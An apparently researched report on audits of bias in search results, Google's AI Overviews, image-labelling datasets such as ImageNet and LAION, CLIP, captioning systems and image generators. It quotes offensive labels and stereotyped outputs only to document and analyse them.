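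On Reuters, 60% of that company's adverts for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. The adverts were therefore 25% more likely to mention arrest when the name was Black-identifying, a gap too large to put down to chance. The gap between some individual names was far larger. On one of the two sites, DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine drew arrest adverts in 81% to 86% of searches, and Geoffrey, Jill and Emma in 23% to 29%. A few names went against the pattern, so the overall gap is more reliable than comparisons between individual names. The adverts appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name, and an employer looking up an applicant could easily have seen such an advert.

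Sweeney could not tell who had caused the gap. The advertiser told her that it had given Google the same advert texts for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. Google denied any racial profiling, but its software let advertisers supply several texts and learned to favour whichever drew more clicks. If people clicked adverts containing "arrest" more often when they appeared beside Black-identifying names, the software would have learned to show those adverts more often with such names, without anyone at either company choosing that.

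The third early study, *'Why do white people have thin lips?'* (2013), examined Google's autocomplete suggestions. The linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts typed the beginnings of questions, such as "why do" or "should", followed by the name of a group, and collected nearly 2,700 completions. They sorted these by the quality each question attributed to the group. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people tended to concern appearance or behaviour, while questions about white people tended to concern sexual attitudes. Questions about Black people and gay people contained more of the negative stereotypes. As the title implies, there were odd questions about every group, so the finding rests on differences in the kind and tone of the questions.

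Autocomplete can show a suggestion to people who never meant to ask that question. Baker and Potts worried that this could spread stereotypes, but they studied the suggestions, not the people who read them. Some years later, in December 2016, Carole Cadwalladr reported in The Observer that Google was completing "are jews" with "evil". Google then removed that suggestion, and in April 2017 it added a link for reporting offensive suggestions and published its rules for removing them.

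### How an image-search audit works

A search engine may give two people different results for the same words because they live in different places, have different browsing histories or searched at different times. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) designed their audit to account for these differences. They examined how Google, Bing, China's Baidu and Russia's Yandex portrayed women and men in image results.

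The search queries "person" and "intelligent person" did not specify gender, so the team could count how often the engine showed each gender. "Woman", "man", "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man" let the team compare how the engine portrayed women and men. The team included "intelligent" because intelligence is stereotypically associated with men, and they expected the word to widen the gaps.

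The researchers collected the images with 240 automated browsers, half Firefox and half Chrome, running from Ohio, northern California and London. Each cleared its history before every query and imitated a user scrolling until at least 100 images had loaded. All the browsers sent the same query at the same time. Ten ran for each combination of engine, place and browser type, so that the researchers could account for random differences in the results. They repeated the whole procedure, running it on 12 and 17 March 2021.

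This gave 30,043 images. The team dropped the 17% without a face and the 14% with several faces. Amazon's image-recognition service then coded the gender expression of each remaining person as female or male and measured the face and the body. A research assistant checked the results for all the images, and the team corrected the software's false positives by hand. The binary coding is a limitation because such software makes errors on transgender people. An audit of one bias can therefore do the reifying that Katzman and colleagues describe.

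The measure of portrayal is older than search engines. Researchers who studied magazines and paintings had noticed that pictures of men tend to show mostly face, while pictures of women show more body. They called this face-ism and measured it with an index:

face-ism index = size of the face ÷ size of the whole visible body.

A passport photograph scores close to 1 and a full-length portrait far lower. Ulloa and colleagues cite evidence that viewers rate people as more intelligent, ambitious and assertive when the face fills more of the picture.

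The audit confirmed that women were under-represented in gender-neutral searches and that their pictures showed less face in proportion to body than men's did. Its design makes chance and personal browsing history unlikely explanations. The results are weaker evidence of what people who rely on Baidu or Yandex see, because all six queries were in English, and users in China and Russia are unlikely to search in English. Baidu also returned only 196 usable images for "intelligent person", compared with 1,030 from Bing.

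### The choice of yardstick

Calling women "under-represented" in search results assumes a share they should have had. For "person", the natural choice is half, since about half of all people are women. The 'right' share is harder to choose for an occupation. In an invented example, 20 of 100 pictures in an image search for "engineer" show women, in a country where women hold 15% of engineering jobs and the public believes they hold 25%. Women are badly under-represented compared with equal shares, but over-represented compared with labour statistics. Their share is also slightly lower than the public believes it to be, so the results might lead people to think the profession is even more male than they already do.

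Different complaints call for different benchmarks. Comparing results with labour statistics, as most occupational audits do, shows whether a search engine exaggerates. Kay and colleagues (2015) found that Google's images exaggerated gender differences between occupations, and Metaxa and colleagues found little improvement in a similar study five years later. But labour statistics describe a particular country, usually the United States, and they reflect past exclusion, so an engine that matched them perfectly would still show very few women to a girl who searched for "engineer".

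Using equal shares as the yardstick avoids that problem, but a page with 50 women in 100 pictures of engineers misinforms anyone who wants to know who does the work, and could make the profession look open when it is not. Public opinion is the best yardstick for whether images add to a stereotype people already hold, which is why Guilbeault and colleagues included it alongside census figures in their study of online images. However, this yardstick is circular, because people form their opinions partly from the pictures they see.

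For many queries, there are no statistics to check the results against. Ulloa and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Bing's images showed too many women for words such as "emotional" and too few for words such as "rational". There are no figures on how many women and men are rational, so the researchers could only compare the two sexes with each other. The same is true of face-ism, Noble's two searches and Sweeney's adverts. In one respect these findings are stronger than the occupational ones, because a reader can see that one group got pornography or arrest records and another did not without first deciding what share of engineers should be women.

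### The AI Overviews episode of August 2026

AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's results, gave this kind of comparison a new and much larger audience. They use what RMIT's *Should you trust Google's AI Overview?* calls retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the web, then passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer. The user sees one piece of advice instead of a list of pages by different authors.

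On 20 August 2026 Tangermann and Christian, writing for the technology site Futurism, followed up a Reddit user's discovery by typing "I'm alone with an African" into a search engine. The AI summary included advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. This was followed by a caveat that being alone with another person is only a concern for someone who feels threatened, and then by more safety tips. "I'm alone with an Indian" produced similar advice, whereas the summary for a Briton contained a suggestion of tea.

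Three days later the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches on Instagram, and the story spread through the French press. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, quotes both answers. The answer about an Italian advised a woman alone with him to enjoy the Italian charm but listen to her intuition if she did not feel safe. The second sentence of the answer about an Algerian already gave the police number and another for emergency text messages. Many retellings left out that the answer about an Italian also mentioned safety. The answers differed in how quickly and strongly they presented the man as a threat.

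Naming a religion could have the same effect as naming a nationality. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, the information retrieval researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) reports that he reproduced a hostile answer to "am alone with a muslim" and got nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the Muslim query led to advice to leave or call 911, while the answer for an Israeli was markedly different. However, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that a query about a Haitian brought the sensible reply that a person's origin changes nothing about being alone with them.

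Two French newsrooms then asked whether the fault lay only with Google's search page. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, repeated the experiment for Numerama with several models and origins, and reported that an AI could suddenly treat the user as being in danger because of the nationality named. Saliou tried the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for the news site Next. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones. All three also portrayed "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the outset. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, whereas ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when it was rephrased as a question. This difference in prompts makes it risky to rank the three, but each chatbot's answers about different groups can still be compared.

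On the first day, Google wrote on the social network X that it agreed the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said that answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) adds that Google told Futurism the cause was the word "alone", which had set off a safety warning. The answers about nationalities then became neutral, although a query about Virginia Beach, an American city, still drew the warning. Hajdari reports that by 26 August HuffPost could no longer reproduce the original answers. Gemini now asked for more context or replied in generic terms.

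The fix may not have lasted, or may not have covered every language. On 2 October Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described AI Overviews that suggested pleasant ways to pass the time with a Belarusian. The advice for an encounter with an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Russian Caucasus, was to assess the threat and look for a crowded place. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and its report is the only one of its kind, so it is weak evidence until someone independently reproduces the results.

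### How far the August tests can be trusted

All of these were paired-query tests, like Sweeney's, so a stable difference between the answers must come from the one word that changed. But Sweeney used more than 2,000 names, while the reports published in August mostly rely on a handful of nationalities and one screenshot for each.

Screenshots are weak evidence when a system answers the same question differently each time. Mitra suggests that Google's answers vary by place, time and user, and that the language model may also pick at random among likely answers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* reports that, in a test from the previous month, one history question asked repeatedly produced materially different answers 43% of the time.

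Suppose the emergency warning appeared in half of all runs, whatever the nationality. Someone who tried one Italian query and one Algerian query would have a one in four chance (½ × ½) of getting a warning for the Algerian query alone. Across ten such pairs, they could expect two or three of these striking contrasts by chance, and those are the ones people post. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the list of nationalities in advance, running each query perhaps fifty times in fresh sessions, and publishing the share of answers with a warning. A gap of 70% against 30% would then be very hard to attribute to chance.

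Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole episode. It would have produced warnings about Britons and Italians as often as about Africans and Algerians, and users had good reason to share those too. But separate testers in English and French found warnings for similar groups of people, and Google did not dispute the results. There is therefore good evidence of some difference between groups, but its size is unknown and can no longer be measured because Google has changed the answers.

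The company's explanation is incomplete. Every query in these pairs contained the word "alone", which can explain why safety warnings appeared, and the Virginia Beach result suggests that it played a part. But a word common to every query can't explain the difference between a warning about an Algerian and a remark about an Italian's charm. The nationality must have influenced either whether the warning appeared or what the model wrote around it.

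Google has another objection to tests of this type. When Common Sense Media called its AI search unsafe for children in July, a spokesperson replied that the report had used "ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people search (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). The same could be said of "I'm alone with a Somali". Few people can have typed it before August, so the tests are almost no guide to how many users got such advice in ordinary searches. But the tests were meant to check whether the system attached danger to some nationalities and not to others, and an artificial sentence can show that.

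A harder problem is that changing one word may change the question. In July 2026 users compared "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" with the same query about a Black doctor and complained that the answers differed, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Different answers might be defensible, because a patient from a group that doctors have often treated badly may have reasons for the preference that other patients lack. So anyone who objects to a gap between paired answers still has to show why the two cases deserve the same reply. That is easy for an Italian and an Algerian, since neither word describes what the man in the room has done.

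### The reply that search only mirrors society

Search companies and their defenders often respond to such findings by saying that search engines reflect what people write and click. Researchers can test this causal claim, at least in part.

Some of the evidence suggests that search engines reflect biases already present in their users and sources. Autocomplete drew on questions that people had typed, and clicks are the most likely explanation for the adverts Sweeney studied. Vlasceanu and Amodio found that image searches for "person" showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. Ulloa and colleagues cite research finding that pictures on Twitter, on Wikipedia and in The New York Times also showed fewer women in various occupations than American labour statistics would predict. A search engine that indexed such pictures faithfully would return too few women without adding any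 bias of its own.

That last finding also shows that the reply is ambiguous, because "society" could mean the workforce or the web. The images exaggerate for many occupations, so they do not mirror the workforce there, but they could still mirror the web perfectly, since the web itself may exaggerate. The web is also a poor record of what people in general think. Pornographers wrote far more of the pages about "black girls" in 2011 than Black girls did. When Common Sense Media checked 2,100 citations in Google's AI answers, 29% led to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, where a few very active users can outweigh everyone else.

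Two observations count against the reply, even as a claim about the web. Ulloa and colleagues note that different engines return very different results for the same query from the same place at the same time. All of them draw on the public web, so the choice of what to index and how to rank it must matter. Results can also change much faster than people's attitudes. The answers about Algerians improved between 23 and 26 August 2026, with no such improvement in French attitudes towards them.

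The mirror reply is weakest for generated summaries. A list of links shows who wrote what, whereas an AI Overview gives advice that may not appear on any page. Google has explained such answers in two ways. It said that the response to the question about doctors was "picking up particular web pages", which is a version of the mirror reply, and added that the Gemini chatbot did not answer that way. Three weeks later it attributed the emergency advice to a safety warning triggered by the word "alone". Google built that warning, so it did not come from what people wrote or clicked. But Saliou found similar bias in ChatGPT and Claude, which points to a source outside Google, most likely the text on which all such models train. Both explanations could be true if Google's warning made a shared stereotype more dangerous by attaching a police number to it.

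Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because they see only the answer and not the pages the software retrieved, the clicks on earlier results or the rules the company applied afterwards. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest search engines. With such data, a team could compare what the web offers for a query with what the engine shows, and so test the claim that search engines mirror the web.

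## Tests of image labelling systems and the data behind them

Some of the largest image collections that developers use to train labelling systems are open to outsiders, unlike the internal data of search engines. Researchers have therefore examined both the labels in the training data and the labels that finished systems give to photographs of faces.

### How slurs became image labels

ImageNet, which first appeared in 2009, contains about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the collection for the ImageNet team and described how it was built. For each noun, the creators queried several image search engines. They then paid online workers to read the noun's definition and click on every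 candidate picture that matched it. A picture entered the collection if enough workers agreed.

This procedure works well for "Burmese cat", but WordNet also contains insults. In 2009 the team removed every noun whose definition included a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this missed insults that had no warning and moral judgements such as "loser". A photograph cannot show that someone is a loser, so workers could only go by appearance.

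In 2019, Kate Crawford, who had popularised the term "representational harm", and the artist Trevor Paglen publicised ImageNet's labels for people. *Excavating AI* describes a smiling woman in a bikini labelled a "slattern, slut", and a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure, loser". ImageNet had categories for "Bad Person" and "Nonperson", and "Hermaphrodite" came under "Bisexual", which came under "Sensualist". Crawford and Paglen also trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload their own photographs. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "microeconomist", and many got racist labels.

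ImageNet Roulette showed what a system could learn from these categories, but few systems had been trained on them. Most research used a subset of 1,000 categories, and Yang and colleagues note that only three of those described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The clearer wrong was that the full collection had offered strangers' photographs for download under insulting labels for ten years.

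Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students check the 2,832 person categories. The students flagged 1,593 as unsafe because the word was offensive or could offend when misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Those categories held 600,040 images, about half of all the pictures of people. Only 158 of the remaining categories described something visible, so the team recommended keeping only those for training, fewer than 6% of the original number. When the team announced the removal of the unsafe images, Crawford and Paglen welcomed it as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper (2019)).

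80 Million Tiny Images, which researchers at MIT and New York University created in 2006, had even fewer safeguards. They copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and used software to download matching pictures from search engines, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester", as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports. The creators apologised, took the collection offline permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They explained that the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were hard to check by eye.

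Withdrawing one collection does not remove the same words from others. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of ImageNet's 1,593 flagged categories in a collection from the Chinese company Tencent, which had also used WordNet. They also found voyeuristic beach photographs in ImageNet and could easily trace the women in them with a face search engine. Some were teachers or medical professionals. Better labels would not have helped these women, because the danger came from their pictures being in the collection.

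### Who gets tagged as a person

Finished systems can also fail by leaving a label out. In *Person, Human, Neither* (2021), Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether six commercial image taggers would tag a portrait as showing a human being. They used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The people pictured had chosen their own race and gender from a short list. The researchers counted the portraits that received no tag such as "person", "human" or "people".

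Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers gave every portrait such a tag. IBM's Watson missed one portrait, Imagga eight, Clarifai 12 and Google's tagger 492. Barlas and colleagues conclude that women and Black people went without a tag more often and that Black women's images had the highest error rates, but their own counts support only part of this conclusion.

| Group | Portraits | Untagged by Google | Untagged by Clarifai | Untagged by Imagga |
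|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 104 | 91 (88%) | 2 | 5 |
| White women | 90 | 86 (96%) | 5 | 1 |
| Asian women | 57 | 56 (98%) | 1 | 0 |
| Latina women | 56 | 56 (100%) | 1 | 2 |
| Black men | 93 | 68 (73%) | 1 | 0 |
| White men | 93 | 64 (69%) | 1 | 0 |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 (77%) | 0 | 0 |
| Latino men | 52 | 31 (60%) | 1 | 0 |

Google left 289 of 307 women (94%) without a human tag, compared with 203 of 290 men (70%). The rates for Black people (81%) and white people (82%) were almost the same. Black women account for the largest number of Google's misses because the database contains more of them than of any other group, but Google missed them at a lower rate than the other three groups of women. Clarifai missed white women most often. Only the results from Imagga and Watson fit the published conclusion, and together they missed nine portraits, six of them of Black women.

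Another of the study's results is better evidence of racial bias. Google's tagger gave 482 of the 492 portraits the tag "face", so it had detected something human. The ten portraits without this tag all show Black people, nine of them women. Black people make up a third of the database, so the probability that all ten would show Black people by chance is below one in 50,000. Clarifai's tagger used the tag "no person" twice, both times for a Black person, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

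Barlas and colleagues describe a missing human tag as potentially dehumanising. Their description is more convincing for those ten portraits than for the other 482. A tagger that returns "face" but not "person" may just output specific words more often than general ones, and someone who reads "face" is unlikely to conclude that the picture shows no human.

### Animal and crime labels in CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that can sort pictures into any categories a user types in. Previously, the developer chose the categories. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions from the web. The model converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To classify a photograph, the user writes some labels and CLIP returns the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's.

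*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's own test of how CLIP labels people. The team gave CLIP 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. The possible labels included 14 combinations of race and gender, such as a Black man or a white woman. The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

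CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and 5.5% of white faces. No other group exceeded 8%. CLIP gave crime labels to 24.9% of white faces, 24.4% of Indian faces and 16.4% of Black faces. A test that counted both kinds together as "offensive labels" would have found almost the same rate for Black faces (30.8%) and white faces (30.4%), and would have missed the gap in non-human labels.

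The list of labels also affected who received the offensive ones. CLIP had given a crime or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19, but this fell to 14.7% when the team added the label "child" without changing the model. CLIP has to assign a label from the list, so it may assign an offensive one when none fits a child well. The percentages therefore depend on the list as well as the model, and can't show how often an ordinary product would call someone a criminal.

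### Whether larger training sets made it worse

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, ran hate-speech detection software on samples of text from two public collections of captioned web images. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs of images and text, and LAION-2B-en has over two billion. The rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive text was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, although many developers had expected more data to dilute the bad examples. However, the software flags a broad range of text, including one caption that was a rude slogan on a T-shirt.

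The same study reported that the larger collection made a model about five times as likely to match Black men's faces with "criminal". In 2024 some of the same researchers tested 14 versions of CLIP that other developers had trained on the two collections. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, used the same 597 portraits as Barlas and colleagues, and offered OpenAI's seven offensive labels plus "human being". Three model designs had versions trained on each collection. These are the shares of men whom each design labelled "criminal", first with the smaller collection and then with the larger:

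| Model design | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% |

With more training data, the large model labelled far more men as criminals, while both small models labelled fewer. The study's abstract states that the probability of this label for Black men rose "by 65%" in the large model, but the rise was 65 percentage points, a sixfold increase.

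The gap between groups could widen even as the overall rate fell. With the larger collection, ViT-B-32 labelled people in every group as criminals less often, but the difference between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 points. In the large model, it grew from 4 to 16 points. Whether the larger collection improved ViT-B-32 depends on whether the aim is to label fewer people as criminals or to treat groups equally.

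These results don't support a general rule that more data makes labelling worse, because only one large design was available in both versions. The two collections also differ in more than size, since the creators of the larger one accepted pairs whose text matched the picture less closely. The researchers acknowledge that a different choice of labels could easily reverse the results. They write that the models put people into the non-human classes, but their own scores for those classes are close to zero. The animal labels that OpenAI had found were almost absent on these uniform portraits.

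Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on more data reproduced subtler human biases in judging character from faces. This suggests that more data can help a model learn common prejudices more precisely.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the image collection and label their apparent gender and race. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, Middle Eastern people appeared 206% more often than expected from their share of the whole collection, Black people 51% more often, and White people 22% less often. A crime word in a caption does not mean the person shown committed a crime, since the picture could be of a victim or a lawyer. But a model trained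 on these images and captions may still learn to associate Middle Eastern and Black people with crime.

The team also measured how much of this bias models pick up. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in the matching pictures, then checked whether a CLIP model trained on the collection placed the word closer to women or to men. The share of women in the pictures predicted about 60% to 70% of the variation in the model's gender bias. The rest could come from indirect associations or from training. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people. *Unmasking LAION-5B*, a 2026 audit, examines a still larger collection for biases of age, gender, race and emotion.

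### Tests of newer models

Current vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in full sentences, so testers look for stereotyped associations in their answers as well as for offensive labels. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) is named after associations between healthcare jobs and particular groups. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) concerns ambiguous pictures or prompts. A tendency to default to men would be consistent with the training data, in which Girrbach and colleagues found more men (42% of the people detected) than women (35%).

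Kayser-Bril's earlier test changed only the skin tone of cartoon characters, whereas *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in real photographs, which makes the comparison more relevant to ordinary users.

Safety training can also hide what a model has learned, as Google's block on the word "gorilla" did. For example, a chatbot may refuse to guess whether a stranger is a criminal. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test models regardless of such safeguards. A refusal also gives no protection if the same learned association influences a caption or hiring recommendation that the model does write.

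Results still depend heavily on the choice of pictures. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), the rate at which CLIP and other models applied "criminal" or "thief" varied greatly between collections of faces. A difference between a 2026 result and OpenAI's 14.4% would therefore not show that labelling has improved or worsened. Vision-language models still make stereotyped associations, but these tests do not establish how often the most widely used products now attach an animal or crime label to someone's photograph.

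### Reading gender, race and emotion from faces

Some systems try to infer a social category from a face. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Developers can reduce these errors by training on more varied faces, and several companies did so after the study.

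More varied faces can't correct a system that lacks the right label. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues ran 2,450 Instagram portraits, which people had tagged with their own gender, through commercial services. The services correctly classified about 98% of women and men who were not transgender, but labelled as many as 38% of transgender men as women. They misclassified every non-binary, agender or genderqueer person because the only available labels were "male" and "female". *To "see" is to stereotype* (2021), by Barlas and colleagues, also finds that image taggers perform poorly on gender, particularly for women, people of colour and non-binary people.

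Google removed gender labels from its image-tagging service in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire software that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces. Removing gender labels prevents misgendering but gives blind users less information. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) examines this dilemma through Facebook's automatic image descriptions. A description can mention a beard or a dress without stating a gender, though many listeners will infer one.

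Race raises a more basic problem, because people often disagree about what they see. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of 648 faces and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.654, and the software's agreement with them averaged 0.638. The software was therefore nearly as good as a person at predicting another person's label, but that is not the same as knowing someone's race. The disagreements were greatest between categories such as white, Latino and Middle Eastern.

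Like Ulloa and colleagues in their search audit, Girrbach and colleagues relied on binary gender labels. They acknowledge this limitation, share the labels only with researchers who accept conditions, and recommend that future collections let people describe themselves. The Chicago portraits come closer to this because the people in them chose their own labels, though only from four races and two genders.

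Emotion software also assumes that a face shows what someone feels. Crawford and Paglen discuss a widely used training set in which ten Japanese women pose expressions such as anger and sadness. A system trained on it learns how those women looked when asked to show anger, which may differ from how people look when they are angry.

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue tested whether emotion recognition systems treat races differently. She ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++, a Chinese service, scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous than white players when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. The study can't show which scores were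 wrong because nobody knows what the players felt, but it seems unlikely that Black players were consistently angrier than white players who smiled as much. If an employer used Face++ to assess job interviews, a Black applicant might have to smile more than a white applicant to get the same score.

### Measuring harm in captions

A caption can harm someone in more ways than a tag can, because it mentions only some of what an image shows and can attach adjectives and actions to people. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Wang, Barocas and colleagues set out to measure all five harms that Katzman and colleagues had described. They ran VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time, on about 32,000 images from two collections: COCO, for which paid workers had written captions, and Conceptual Captions, which used text from web pages.

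The team compared up to four descriptions of each image: people's labels for everything in it, the system's labels, people's captions and the system's caption. Comparing them helps to locate a fault. If people labelled a woman's tie and the system's image model also detected it, but the final caption left it out, the fault must lie in the language model or the captions it learned from. The team found that VinVL mentioned ties significantly less often when the person was a woman. The calculation allowed for the size and position of objects, so smaller or less central ties are an unlikely explanation.

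To study stereotyping, they also looked for words that a picture did not justify, such as "gun" when no gun was shown. In COCO, 65% of the system's captions contained at least one such word. This is a deliberately generous upper limit, and most of these errors may have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, the method counted "street" as an error where people had written "road", because WordNet treats a street as a kind of road. Someone still has to read the flagged captions and judge which ones repeat a stereotype.

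Many demeaning words also have harmless meanings, so Wang and colleagues gave a range as well as a best estimate when counting them. They estimated that 28 of the 14,560 system captions for Conceptual Captions contained a demeaning word, with a range of 7 to 613 depending on which meanings count. For COCO, the estimate was zero. Human-written captions contained more such words in both collections, probably because VinVL's captions were blander and less varied.

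The team treated failing to mention a person as another way of demeaning them. VinVL left out people with darker skin 1.1 percentage points more often than people with lighter skin, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so the difference could be chance. The team also searched for insults with a particular history, such as calling Black men "boys" or Black people animals. They found 27 captions with such insults in COCO and 45 in Conceptual Captions, mostly describing women as "girls".

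Wang and colleagues found no especially surprising harms, but they warn that this may be because of the pictures in the collections. If a collection has no photographs of a Dalit wedding or a transgender rights march, a good score on it doesn't show how the system would describe one. The study's main value is its method, which measures the harms separately. A single "bias score" would have combined the 65%, the 28 captions and the missing ties, although each has a different margin of error and would need a different remedy.

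### The European Union's ban on some biometric categorisation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bans the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

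The list leaves out gender, age and disability, so the ban does not cover a camera that sorts shoppers into men and women or a body scanner with one button for each sex. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude categorisation by clothes or accessories, so software that guesses someone's religion from a headscarf may escape the ban, even though guessing it from the shape of a face is banned. The ban also does not cover a label like the one Google Photos gave Alciné, because the software was not designed to infer his race.

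Two further exceptions cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The first lets developers check whether a training collection includes enough people of each race, as Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M. The second is harder to defend, because a wrong category can harm someone more in a police investigation than almost anywhere else.

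Systems that infer other sensitive characteristics, or that read emotions outside work and school, can still count as "high-risk" under the Act. Their providers must then manage risks, check their data and arrange human oversight. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

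## Tests of image generators

The captions that Wang and colleagues studied could leave out a person's gender or skin colour, but an image generator has to depict them. When someone types "a lawyer", the system has to supply the lawyer's face, skin colour, clothes and office.

### How a pattern in the data gets stronger

Most of the image generators that researchers have audited are diffusion models. During training, developers gradually add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the user's text. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) points out that the model must infer everything the text doesn't specify, so the picture follows the norms of the training data.

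Those norms can come out stronger than they went in. Suppose 70% of the training pictures of lawyers show men. A generator that copied the data's proportions would make 70 of every 100 lawyers men, and one that always produced the likeliest kind of picture would make all 100 men. Real generators usually fall somewhere between, because developers tune them to favour typical, recognisable images. A simple way to model that preference is to square each share and rescale:

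men's share = 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 84%.

Cubing the shares to model a stronger preference gives 93%. An even split would stay even, and a female majority would grow in the same way.

It is hard to establish how much image generators amplify the biases in their training data. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that some biases were milder in Stable Diffusion's training data than in its output. But *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that much of the apparent increase arose because training captions often state a person's gender, while test prompts usually don't. The gap shrank sharply when the comparison allowed for this. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping the model fixed, changing only the settings that control how it removes noise, and checking whether the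 gender balance in its images of lawyers shifts.

Developers can also increase bias before training starts. According to *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI found that filtering explicit pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data had increased bias.

### The early audits

Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptions, and made 100 images for each. "An attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, though none of these prompts mentioned race.

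Bianchi and colleagues also tested ten occupations. The generated software developers were 99% white, compared with 56% of American software developers, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant appeared to be a woman. White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the American workforce, yet most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the chefs were white. Exaggerating the workforce figures would not reverse that order. Bianchi and colleagues connect the result to prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

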